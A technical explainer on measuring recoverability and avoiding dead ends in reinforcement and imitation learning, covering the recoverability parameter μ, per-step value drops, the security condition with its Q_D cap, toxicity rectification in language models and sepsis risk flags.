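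Setting the required probability of success directly makes the best policy more complicated, because it can depend on the cost so far. Suppose one action costs 5, reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, while another costs 1 and leads to the goal 60% of the time and a dead end 40% of the time. Roche and colleagues show that, for some required probabilities, it is best to try the first action a fixed number of times and then switch to the second. Since the original state is the same before every attempt, it has to be extended to include the cost so far for a policy to specify when to switch.

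## How much does a single mistake cost?

Any measure of how good a state is can also measure how much value an action loses. In the database repair, adopting the wrong diagnosis moves the agent from a state where its best possible chance of reaching the goal is 0.95 to one where it is 0.90, so the mistake lowers a perfect player's chance of success by 0.05. The smaller this loss, the more recoverable the action.

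### The price of a mistake to an expert

The fullest theory of such prices comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's behaviour without seeing the rewards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a recoverability parameter μ for this setting. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from state s if action a comes first and the expert makes every later choice. Then

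μ = max [Q(s, a_E) − Q(s, a)],

where a_E is the expert's own action in s and the maximum runs over all states, actions and steps. If μ = 2, no single wrong action costs more than two units of reward, provided that the expert takes over afterwards. The expert need not be optimal, so μ describes a problem together with a particular expert.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order. That order is right for costs, but for rewards it limits how much better than the expert an action can be, so any problem with an optimal expert would satisfy the condition with μ = 0.

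The parameter limits how far small errors can compound. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's recorded actions. Suppose a task lasts H steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is at most εt. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the worst case, in which the learner can't recover after a mistake and loses the whole reward at every later step. Adding up εt over the H steps then gives a loss that grows as εH².

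DAgger, the algorithm introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), adds states that the learner reaches to the training data. The learner acts, the expert labels each state with the action it would have taken there, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

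The bound for this method follows from the performance difference lemma. The expert's expected total minus the learner's equals the sum, over all H steps, of the average loss caused by the learner's actions in the states the learner visits. An action that matches the expert's causes no loss, and any other causes a loss of at most μ. If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate ε, the total loss is therefore at most μHε.

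With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and μ = 2, the cloning bound εH² is 100, the total reward available, and the interactive bound μHε is 2. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε is the error rate on the expert's states in the cloning bound but on the learner's own states in the interactive bound, where low error may be harder to achieve.

### Loops and cliffs

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small examples that show what μ depends on. In the loop, the agent earns reward by staying in one good state. A wrong action takes it out of that state, but the expert's next action brings it back, so μ = 1. In the cliff, one wrong action drops the agent into a state it can never leave. An agent that falls at the first step loses all the reward, so μ equals the length of the task.

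A cloned learner can do badly in both. In the loop, it may reach a state where it has never seen the expert act and keep making mistakes there until the end, even though it could return in one step. Interactive training fixes this, and a learner that errs 1% of the time in every state then loses about 1 unit out of 100. On the cliff, a learner with the same error rate loses about 37 units on average, and better examples of how to recover don't help because recovery is impossible after the fall. Swamy and colleagues prove that in problems like the cliff, the error rate must shrink in proportion to 1/H for the loss to grow only in proportion to H.

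*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) adds an intermediate case, where the expert needs k steps to recover. It compares cloning and DAgger with FAIL, a method that tries to make the learner's next states resemble the expert's. The table shows how the loss grows in the worst case.

| Recovery by the expert | Cloning | FAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | εH² | εH | εH |
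| In k steps | εH² | εH² | kεH |
| Impossible | εH² | εH² | εH² |

Recovery also depends on what the learner has seen. Spencer and colleagues show that if the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning loses at most CμHε. With C = 5 and the earlier numbers, the bound is 10 units instead of 100. So an expert who sometimes enters bad states and recovers is a better teacher than one who never enters them. But such demonstrations can't lower μ, which depends only on the task and the expert's skill.

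### One fatal action sets the value for the whole problem

Since μ is a maximum, a single bad action in a single state determines it. Deleting the only backup from the clean state lowers a perfect player's expected return by 0.95. μ is then at least 0.95 whether the agent has one such command among ten or among ten thousand, even if it never comes close to using it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that a low μ requires every suboptimal action to do little harm, which is unrealistic where some actions are dangerous.

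Their alternative uses the whole distribution of prices. During training, the expert takes over whenever the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p. If this happens at a share δ of steps, and ε is the learner's remaining error rate on the states where the expert stepped in, the loss is at most

pH + δεH².

The first term covers the minor mistakes that the expert lets pass, and the second covers the serious ones. With H = 100, ε = 0.01, p = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. If some of the serious mistakes are fatal, μ could be 100, and the bound μHε would also be 100. The improved bound requires someone who can estimate action values well enough to know when to step in.

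Considering the worst case is still useful when others can push an agent into states it would never choose. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a system that recommends actions to a group, such as a route planner for drivers. They construct a case in which the learned recommendations match the expert's in every state that obedient users reach. A single user who disobeys can still lead the group into states with no expert examples. The incentive to disobey can then exceed the incentive under the expert's recommendations by an amount proportional to H. An average over the states normally visited would not reflect this danger.

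### When the only reward is pass or fail

Agent benchmarks often give one reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. No single action can then lower the expected total reward by more than 1, so μ = 2 is impossible. The cloning bound also changes. Foster and colleagues give its general form as RHε, where R is the largest possible total reward. This equals εH² when each step can earn up to 1, and εH when the whole run can earn at most 1.

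| Bound for H = 100, ε = 0.01 | Reward at every step, μ = 2 | Pass or fail, μ = 0.95 | Pass or fail, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, RHε | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Interactive, μHε | 2 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The fiftyfold gap in the first column almost disappears in the second. Interactive training keeps a clear advantage only if no mistake reduces the expert's chance of success more than slightly, as in the third column. The ratio μ/R, the largest share of the total reward that one mistake can eliminate, is therefore more informative than μ alone.

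Li and Zhang derive a similar ratio from the cost of training data. If asking the expert about one state costs C times as much as one recorded state, their interactive method has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. For a pass-or-fail task, that threshold is 10 when μ = 0.1 but about 1.05 when μ = 0.95, so interaction has no real advantage in the second case. On several of their simulated robot-control tasks, which run for 1,000 steps and accumulate rewards, their learner matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states.

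*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) treats writing code over several turns as "one-step recoverable", which its proof takes to mean that an action's advantage is capped at 1. If the only reward is 1 for a program that passes, no mistake can lose more than 1, so the cap holds automatically, even in a task where one bad edit is fatal. Recovery is presumably easy in code writing because the model can replace the whole program at the next turn, and a cap of 1 doesn't express that.

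Even with rewards at every step, the contrast between εH² and μHε may make interaction look more valuable than it is. Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective, by comparing whole runs instead of single actions. If the learner uses the same policy at every step and can represent a deterministic expert exactly, the loss in reward after n demonstrations is of order R log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This bound doesn't depend on H if R is fixed. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on it when data is measured by the number of demonstrations, even in problems where recovery is easy.

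Experiments partly support this. Spencer and colleagues found that cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy because the learner can represent the expert, and that errors still compound in real robotics, where it often can't. A high μ therefore means that a mistake can add a lot to the learner's loss, but the actual loss also depends on whether the learner makes such mistakes.

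### The value lost at each step of a run

For a particular failed run, the relevant prices are those of the steps that the agent actually took. Shen and colleagues define the value drop at step t as

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ),

where hₜ is the history after t steps. When one adds up the drops, the intermediate values cancel and leave the initial success probability minus the final outcome. A failed run has an outcome of 0, so its drops sum to V(h₀). Dividing each drop by V(h₀) gives that step's share of responsibility, and the shares sum to one. A negative share marks a partial recovery.

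Suppose the repair agent passes through the four states of the earlier example in order and then fails. The same subtraction works with the best goal probability P*.

| Step | Drop in V | Share | Drop in P* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the wrong diagnosis | 0.50 | 71% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Corrupts most of the backup | 0.19 | 27% | 0.88 | 93% |
| Deletes the backup | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2% |
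| Total | 0.70 | | 0.95 | |

Which step is worst therefore depends on whose later actions we assume when measuring the cost. Someone who wants to improve the agent's reasoning would start with the diagnosis, while someone who sets its file permissions would start with the backup.

The step into the dead end loses almost nothing by either standard. A drop to zero can't be larger than the value just before it, so entering a dead end causes a large loss only from a state that was still promising. In this example, an evaluator who blames the failure on the first dead state would pick the step with the smallest loss of the three.

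A drop in value combines the effects of choice and luck. It measures how much worse an action was than the agent's average choice only if the environment is deterministic, as Shen and colleagues note. Suppose the agent with the corrupted backup runs the salvage tool instead of deleting the file. Its chance of success beforehand was 0.01, because it thinks of the tool only half the time, and choosing the tool raises the chance to 0.02. If the tool then fails and destroys what is left, the chance falls to zero. The net drop is 0.01, the same as for deleting the file, even though the agent took the best available action. Distinguishing the two cases requires a value for the point after the agent chooses but before the result occurs.

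Drops in an agent's own chance of success also can't reveal a mistake that it always makes. From the clean state, the agent's chance falls by 0.50 in the one run out of five where it adopts the wrong diagnosis, and rises by 0.125 in the other four. These changes must average to zero because V already averages over everything the agent might do next. If the agent adopted the wrong diagnosis every time, its chance from the clean state would already be 0.20, so the step would show no drop.

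The mistake would still reduce P* by 0.05. The reductions caused by all the agent's choices in a run add up to P*(s₀) − V(s₀) on average, which is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for the original agent. This is the performance difference lemma again, with a perfect player as the expert.

Shares of responsibility are also less reliable when the initial chance of success is small. If V(h₀) is 0.02, an error of 0.01 in one estimate shifts half of the responsibility. Shen and colleagues, who measured value drops in failed coding runs, treat a task as "doomed" from the start if the agent's pass rate is one in eight or less. A harmless but useless command can also lower the value, because it uses up part of the step budget.

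### Expected Recovery Regret

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu evaluate a whole method of recovering from failed tool calls rather than individual steps. Their measure, Expected Recovery Regret, compares the method's loss with that of the best possible policy. Each step with an unresolved failure adds 1 to the loss, in addition to a penalty for text, and a discount factor γ gives later losses less weight.

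By the performance difference lemma, this regret is a discounted sum of action prices. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu don't measure the prices. They assume that each is roughly proportional to the step's text cost times the probability that the agent has not recovered, and after rescaling they arrive at what they call a law:

regret ≈ (1 − ES)/(1 − γ), with ES = RR/(1 + λC).

ES is an efficiency score, RR is the share of runs that succeed, C is the text cost of a run on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on that cost. The paper sets γ to 0.9 and λ to 0.5. An agent with RR = 0.9 and C = 0.2 then has an ES of 0.82 and a predicted regret of about 1.8.

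The researchers tested the formula on four tool-use benchmarks, using four open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 200 simulated runs for each combination of benchmark, model and recovery method. The methods ranged from no recovery procedure to their own system, FORTIFY, which retrieves examples of similar failures and their fixes.

| Method | Success rate | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Observed regret |
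|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery procedure | 38.2% | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| ToolBench | 61.5% | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 69.9% | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 78.7% | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| FORTIFY | 94.7% | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The predictions are within about 4% of the observed values. A simpler score, RR − λC, ranked the methods in the same order, but its estimates of the regret were off by 15% on average.

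The fit is hard to reconcile with the definition of observed regret, which compares each policy with the best one tested. FORTIFY has the lowest regret in the table, so if it is the reference, its regret should be 0, not 1.87. Unless an unlisted method did much better, the observed figures must use a different reference. Subtracting 1.87 from every row, as the definition would require, leaves CRITIC with a regret of 1.58 against a prediction of 3.39.

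A related problem is that the formula overstates regret when some failures are unavoidable, because it compares a policy with a flawless agent rather than the best achievable one. It gives zero regret only when the efficiency score is 1, which means that every run succeeds at no cost. But the best possible policy has zero regret by definition, even if it sometimes fails through bad luck. In the repair example, the best policy succeeds 95% of the time from the clean state, and the formula would assign it a regret of 0.5 even if its commands were free.

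Differences between methods don't depend on the reference, so they are more reliable. Observed regret is 5.30 lower with FORTIFY than with no recovery procedure, and predicted regret is 5.02 lower. This supports using the efficiency score to compare recovery methods under similar conditions, although some agreement is expected because failures and text costs enter both quantities. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may account for part of the fit and that they haven't tried another. They also found that the formula predicts poorly when costs vary widely between runs, because a few very high-cost recoveries raise the observed regret but leave the prediction unchanged.

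Even a corrected version would grade a policy rather than a state. The regret is an average over many failures, and Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say they don't intend it to predict single runs. An agent's average doesn't show whether it has just deleted the only backup or hit a fault that a single retry would fix. The measure can help a developer choose a recovery method, but an operator deciding whether to stop a run needs an estimate for the state that run has reached.

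## How does the security condition turn dead ends into limits on action?

An agent new to a task has to learn by trying things, and in some tasks almost everything it tries is fatal. In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues called the combination of many dead ends and distant rewards the "bridge effect". Their remedy, the security condition, limits how often an agent may choose an action. The more likely the action is to lead to a dead end, the lower the limit.

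### The bridge effect

Suppose an agent must cross a bridge 15 steps long. At each step, one action moves it forward and three make it step off. If it picks actions at random, it gets across about once in a billion attempts, and it earns no reward until then. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes a similar problem, the blind cliff walk, where only one sequence of actions leads through N states to the only reward. An agent acting at random needs about 2ᴺ steps to find that reward.

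The agent learns little from long falls. Stepping off produces no signal, and the agent may keep choosing actions for a random number of steps before the run ends. In their patent application for the method, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) point out that the agent learns almost nothing useful from these steps. They add that physical falls are expensive, as when a robot learning to walk across a table keeps dropping off the edge.

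The application gives two conflicting definitions of the bridge effect, both for an agent that acts at random for N steps. In one passage, the effect exists if, for every N above 1, the agent is less likely to reach a positive reward than to enter a dead end. In another, it exists if the agent is less likely to reach a bad terminal state than to enter a dead end. The first definition fits the idea better. The second can hold even where a random agent usually succeeds, because a run that fails by way of a dead end always enters the dead end first.

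Rewarding the agent for novelty, a common aid to exploration, doesn't solve the problem, because the places below the bridge are as new as those on it. Novelty may also draw an agent towards danger. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest it did this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

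### The condition

Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to a dead end, and F_D(s, a) the probability that it ends the run in failure at once. In their 2021 paper, Fatemi and colleagues require that

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ,

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and λ is any number from 0 to 1. If a treatment leads to a dead end or death with probability 80%, for example, a doctor following the rule would choose it at most 20% of the time. In the database repair, a clean-up script that deletes the only backup in 70% of cases could have a probability of at most 30%. The agent could never choose a script that always deletes the backup, and it could choose a harmless one as often as it liked.

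The condition is strictest when λ equals the action's actual risk, so requiring it for every λ means π(s, a) ≤ 1 − [P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a)].

The security condition is a weak form of safety. An action with risk r that the agent chooses with probability 1 − r adds r(1 − r) to the chance of disaster at that step, which can be as much as 25%. Several risky actions can add up to far more. For example, a state might offer one safe action and ten that are each fatal 90% of the time. An agent that picks among all eleven uniformly at random has an 82% chance of disaster, yet it satisfies the condition because it chooses each risky action about 9% of the time, below the 10% limit.

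In some states, no policy can satisfy the condition. Suppose the backup is mostly corrupted and the repair agent can only run the salvage tool, which leads to a dead end 98% of the time, or delete the backup. Under the condition, the agent can run the tool at most 2% of the time and can never delete the backup, but it has to choose one of the two.

### An auxiliary problem with one penalty

A learning agent can't apply the condition directly, because it knows neither the transition probabilities nor which states are dead. It can observe when a run ends badly, however, and Fatemi and colleagues use this to build a second decision problem alongside the original one:

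1. Keep the states, actions and transition probabilities of the original task.
2. Give a reward of −1 for any transition into a bad terminal state.
3. Give a reward of 0 for every other transition, including one that ends in success.
4. Set the discount factor γ to 1, so that a late failure counts as much as an early one.

A failed run now totals −1 and any other run totals 0, so the expected total is minus the probability of failure. Let Q_D(s, a) be the highest expected total that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. Then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of failure after a, and the "maximum hope of a positive outcome" is 1 + Q_D(s, a). If every run must end in success or failure, 1 + Q_D(s, a) is also the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal after a.

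The fourth step matters because dead-end trajectories vary in length. With γ = 0.95, a dead end in which the agent takes 50 steps to fail would have a value of only −0.08, which is higher than the value of a state where the agent faces a 10% risk of immediate failure and is otherwise sure to succeed. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* does use discounting, so its proofs only hold if failure follows within a fixed number of steps.

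To see what −Q_D measures, consider the four kinds of state that can follow the action.

| Next state | Smallest chance of failure from there | Contribution to −Q_D(s, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | P_D(s, a) |
| Bad terminal state | 1 | F_D(s, a) |
| Good terminal state | 0 | 0 |
| Any other state | Below 1 | M_D(s, a) |

For any given state and action, the contributions add up to

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D.

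The last term, M_D, is the probability that the agent survives this step but fails later despite playing as well as possible from then on. If every run ends in success or failure, one can calculate M_D by multiplying the probability of each next state s′ in which the agent survives by 1 − P*(s′) and adding the results.

Suppose the repair agent considers rebuilding the damaged table in place. Rebuilding destroys the only usable copy of the data 10% of the time and ends the session in failure 5% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, it leads to a state from which the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8. Then P_D = 0.10, F_D = 0.05 and M_D = 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Even if it follows the best policy afterwards, the agent fails with probability 0.32.

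### Why the cap satisfies the condition

Fatemi and colleagues cap each action's probability at the maximum hope that it leaves:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

The cap π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a) satisfies the security condition. If P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then −Q_D(s, a) ≥ P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, because M_D is a probability and can't be negative. So 1 + Q_D(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ, and any policy that obeys the cap has π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ. The cap doesn't contain λ, so it works for every λ, and it doesn't require separate estimates of P_D and F_D.

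The cap is stricter than the condition by M_D. For the in-place rebuild, the condition allows a probability of up to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, while the cap allows up to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

The two limits differ most near a dead end. Suppose a command always corrupts most of the backup, leaving a state with P*(s) = 0.02. That state is not dead, so P_D and F_D are both zero and the security condition lets the agent choose the command every time, while the cap allows it at most 2% of the time. If the salvage tool's chance of working fell from 2% to zero, both limits would fall to zero, the security condition's from 100% and the cap from only 2%.

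The security condition classifies states as either dead or not dead, but it limits actions by degree, in proportion to their chance of leading directly to a dead state. The cap that enforces the condition also grades the states, because it counts the risk of failing later from states that are still alive. Applying the cap therefore requires a graded estimate of the chance of success, even though the definition of a dead end is strict. This is convenient in practice, since a near-dead end is almost as bad as a dead one, but it means that an agent under the cap avoids more than just dead ends.

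Both rules can exclude the best policy. From the clean state, the best available repair fails 5% of the time by chance, so the cap lets the agent choose it at most 95% of the time, even if every alternative is worse. If those failures lead straight to a dead end, the security condition has the same effect. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri avoid this problem by training two policies on the same experience. They use the capped policy to explore and train an uncapped one to pick the action with the highest estimated value in the original task.

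### The secure random walk

The simplest capped explorer is the secure random walk, which chooses actions in proportion to their caps:

π(s, a) = [1 + Q_D(s, a)] / Σ_b [1 + Q_D(s, b)],

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. If every cap is zero, the agent picks at random. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start with Q_D = 0 for every action, which they call a "presumption of innocence". After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the next state. The −1 from a failure therefore spreads backwards from the end of a fall to the step that caused it.

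Even partly learned estimates help a great deal on the 15-step bridge. The table assumes that the estimate for stepping forward stays at its initial value of 0 and that the three fatal actions have the same estimate.

| Estimated Q_D for stepping off | Chance of stepping forward | Chance of crossing the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| −0.5 | 40% | 1 in 930,000 |
| −0.9 | 77% | 2% |
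| −0.99 | 97% | 64% |
| −1 | 100% | 100% |

The explorer doesn't have to investigate dead ends thoroughly for the other policy to learn the task. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri state that, in a finite problem and under standard conditions on the learning rate, the estimates for the original task converge to the correct values as long as the agent keeps visiting every state that isn't dead. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, the estimates for dead ends are correct from the start, because they begin at zero.

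They also state that the secure random walk always satisfies the security condition. That is true if the caps in a state add up to at least 1, as they do whenever one action leaves success certain. But if the sum is smaller than 1, dividing by it raises the probabilities above the caps. With the corrupted backup, the caps are 0.02 for the salvage tool and 0 for deletion, so the walk always chooses the salvage tool. That choice is sensible, but the condition allows it at most 2% of the time.

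The guarantee also depends on how well the agent has learned Q_D. Fatemi and colleagues prove that an approximation is enough if it equals −1 in dead ends, is never positive, and never exceeds the value given by looking one step ahead. Estimates for other states can be inaccurate as long as they meet the last two requirements. If the estimates for dead ends have only reached −0.9, the limit on an action that is certain to be fatal is 10% instead of zero. Deep networks tend to overestimate values, which makes the limit too loose.

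At the start of training, every cap is 1, so the caps provide no protection. The agent has to reach dead ends repeatedly before the caps begin to limit its actions. That is acceptable in a simulated game but not in a hospital, so Fatemi and colleagues learned Q_D from existing patient records for their study of intensive care.

### Results on a bridge and in a video game

The bridge experiments compared the secure random walk with three standard ways of exploring. One usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random 10% of the time. Another, Boltzmann exploration, chooses actions more often the higher their estimated value. The third favours actions the agent has seldom tried. All used Q-learning, a method that stores and updates an estimate for each action in each state. In every run, the agent started at one end of the bridge, and any step off it began a fall of random length.

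Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the standard methods on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15, and report that such methods may need millions of episodes to learn a reasonable policy. The secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes. On the shortest bridge, they also varied how often the agent used secure exploration instead of its current best guess. It learned fastest when it always explored securely.

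The size of the difference is convincing for this task, but the task suits the method unusually well. One action is always perfectly safe and every mistake is fatal, so an agent that avoids dead ends can do almost nothing but cross. In a task with many safe but useless actions, the secure random walk could spend just as long on them as an ordinary one.

Fatemi and colleagues also extended the method to deep networks and, in a second set of experiments, again compared the secure random walk with standard methods, this time on Montezuma's Revenge. The game combines both parts of the bridge effect. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down ladders, jump onto a pole and a platform, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder before collecting a key, the first reward. DQN, an early deep-learning agent that explored with occasional random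 actions, scored zero after 200 million frames. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* notes that an agent acting entirely at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Later progress on the game didn't depend on avoiding danger. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to promising states the agent has already reached and explores from there. It substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million points. One version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because losing a life carried no penalty. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri list losing a life as one possible bad terminal state, and with that label the cap would discourage this useful shortcut. But the sacrifices often left the agent on its last life when it reached the treasure room, and a bug in the game software then prevented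 it from going on to the next level. That was a real dead end, and a penalty for each lost life would have been only a rough guide to it. The value of Q_D thus depends on which endings the designer labels as bad.

### Dead ends in generated text

*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao, Fatemi, Cheung and Shabanian, 2023) applies the method to language models to keep them from producing toxic text, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and a bad terminal state is a finished toxic text.

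Strict dead ends don't suit toxic text generation, because people disagree about what is toxic and the same opening can lead to many endings. Cao and colleagues instead define a β-dead-end as a text from which a toxic ending follows with probability at least β. Their softer security condition limits an action's probability to at most 1 − βλ, where λ is the probability that the action leads to a β-dead-end. Adding a token has only one possible result, so λ is either 0 or 1. With β = 0.8, the model can give a token that leads to a β-dead-end a probability of at most 20%. The cap is still 1 + Q_D for any β.

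The researchers trained a small network to estimate Q_D from 312,000 examples, with a separate toxicity classifier supplying the −1 rewards. The network learned from the continuations that actually occurred in the training data, not from the best possible ones. Using the best possible continuation would make every text look recoverable, because with so many tokens to choose from, some token the network has never seen in that position will almost always have an estimate near zero. The resulting estimate is closer to V(s) than to P*(s), since a text can count as lost when typical continuations turn toxic, even if a careful writer could rescue it. Typical continuations fail at least as often as the best ones, so exact values of this kind give a cap that is stricter than necessary but still satisfies the condition.

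Another setting, ε, tightens the cap further by removing any token for which 1 + Q_D is below ε. The next table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic when GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed 10,000 prompts. The rejection filter samples up to four continuations and stops at the first that a classifier rates as harmless.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
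| GPT-2 alone | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Rejection filter | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Cap with ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Cap and filter together | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Much of the benefit came from the extra strictness. On a set of especially difficult prompts, the cap without ε reduced the toxicity rate of the larger GPT-2 XL from 61.1% to 30.8%. Setting ε to 0.3 reduced it to 10.1%, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose from 17.5 to 21.6. Without retraining, the same network reduced GPT-3's toxicity rate on these prompts from 53.8% to 4.9%.

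All these toxicity figures come from an automated classifier scoring continuations of at most 20 tokens. Human raters saw a smaller advantage. Comparing the method with an earlier one on 150 prompts, they judged its output less toxic in 26.6% of cases, more toxic in 15.3%, and tied in the rest.

Cao and colleagues also tried switching on the cap partway through a sentence. One prompt described a taxi driver who drives away yelling. Without the cap, GPT-2 XL continued it with a death threat, which the classifier gave a 96.2% probability of being toxic. That probability fell to 2.6% with the cap on from the start, and to 5.4% when the cap came on after the model had written "I'm going to". When the cap came on one word later, after "kill", the probability was 44.1%.

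## Where should the line be drawn when a state is almost dead?

A learned estimate of the chance of failure is almost never exactly 1, so finding dead ends in practice requires a value threshold, the estimated value below which a state or action counts as lost. In a finite model with exact values, some threshold always separates the dead ends from everything else. But that threshold may be so close to the value of certain failure that no estimate is precise enough to use it.

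### A threshold that exists but may be useless

Fatemi and colleagues state their 2021 theorem in terms of Q_D(s, a), which is minus the smallest achievable probability of failure after taking action a in state s. Actions that are certain to lead to a dead end or immediate failure have Q_D = −1. Every model has a threshold δ_D, strictly between −1 and 0, such that Q_D(s, a) ≥ δ_D for all other state-action pairs.

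Every action that is not certain to be fatal has a value above −1. There are finitely many of these values, so one is the lowest, and any threshold between −1 and that value works. However, Fatemi and colleagues concede in their proof that the lowest value might be "very close to -1 in principle".

Suppose the repair agent can try once to salvage a corrupted backup. The attempt succeeds with probability ε and otherwise destroys what is left, so its value is −(1 − ε). If ε is 0.02, the value is −0.98, and a threshold of −0.99 separates this state from the one with the deleted backup. If ε is 0.005, the value is −0.995, and the same threshold misclassifies a live state as dead. Any threshold of −1 + η leads to this error when ε is above zero but below η. A working threshold therefore exists for each model, but no single threshold works for all of them. A handful of reruns also can't distinguish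 a very small ε from zero.

With infinitely many states, there may be no threshold. If a model contains one such state for each ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the values get arbitrarily close to −1. Fatemi and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to continuous states, but this result needs an extra assumption that rules out such sequences. The assumption matters for their sepsis study, where each state is a list of 64 numbers.

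The gap can also be tiny when no single event is unlikely. If a recovery takes 20 commands in a row that each work half the time, and any failure is final, the best goal probability is about one in a million. In a model with n states and smallest positive transition probability m, a live state has a best goal probability of at least mⁿ, because some path to the goal visits no state twice. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that from a state that is not a rescue state, no policy succeeds with probability above 1 − mⁿ. With m = 0.5 and 1,000 states, mⁿ is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

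Unlike the strict label, a value threshold also depends on the size of the transition probabilities. If ε is known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.1, the state is certainly alive, but its chance of success could be above or below 5%.

### One chance or fifty

If the agent can repeat an action, a very small chance of that action working doesn't make the state a near-dead end. The table gives the chance of success for a salvage tool that works 1% of the time, under different assumptions about the tries.

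| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One try | 1% |
| 50 harmless, independent tries | 39.5% |
| 50 tries, each with a 10% chance of ruining the data | 9% |
| 50 tries with a tool that can read 1% of disks and always fails on the rest | 1% |

The probability in the second row is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰. In the last row, the 1% reflects uncertainty about the disk rather than a separate chance of success on each try, so trying again doesn't make recovery more likely.

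The number of tries left is part of the state, so a recoverable state can gradually become almost dead. The chance of success is 39.5% with 50 tries left, 9.6% with 10, and 1% with one. A 5% threshold would classify a state with six tries left as recoverable and a state with five left as dead, although the failed try between them lowers the chance by less than one percentage point. The agent's own chance also depends on how long it persists. An agent that always gives up after three tries has a 3% chance of success, even if many more tries remain.

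### Flags in Life-Gate and in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues first tried thresholds on Life-Gate, the grid with a dead region where the agent moves towards a death gate whatever action it takes. Elsewhere in the grid, every action has a 40% chance of pushing the agent one cell to the right. A live cell with a dead cell on its right therefore has at least a 40% risk of death, compared with 100% in the dead region.

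The researchers trained two value functions: V_D, the state value in a problem with a reward of −1 for failure, and V_R, the state value in a mirror-image problem with a reward of +1 for success. In a dead end, V_D should be −1 and V_R should be 0. They stopped before training fully converged and found that thresholds of −0.7 for V_D and 0.7 for V_R separated the dead region from most of the rest, with a few errors, including dead cells in the top row whose values had not fallen far enough. A V_D threshold well above −1 allows for such learning errors, but it can identify dead ends only if few live states have a risk above 70%. The researchers suggest a V_D threshold of −0.2 for early warnings, while escape is still possible.

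The sepsis study applied the same idea to the hospital records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covered four hours, and the 25 treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Fatemi and colleagues trained one network to estimate Q_D and another to estimate Q_R, its counterpart for success. They raised a red flag on a patient's state when the median of Q_D over the 25 treatments fell below −0.25 and the median of Q_R fell below 0.75. They used less strict thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85 for a yellow flag.

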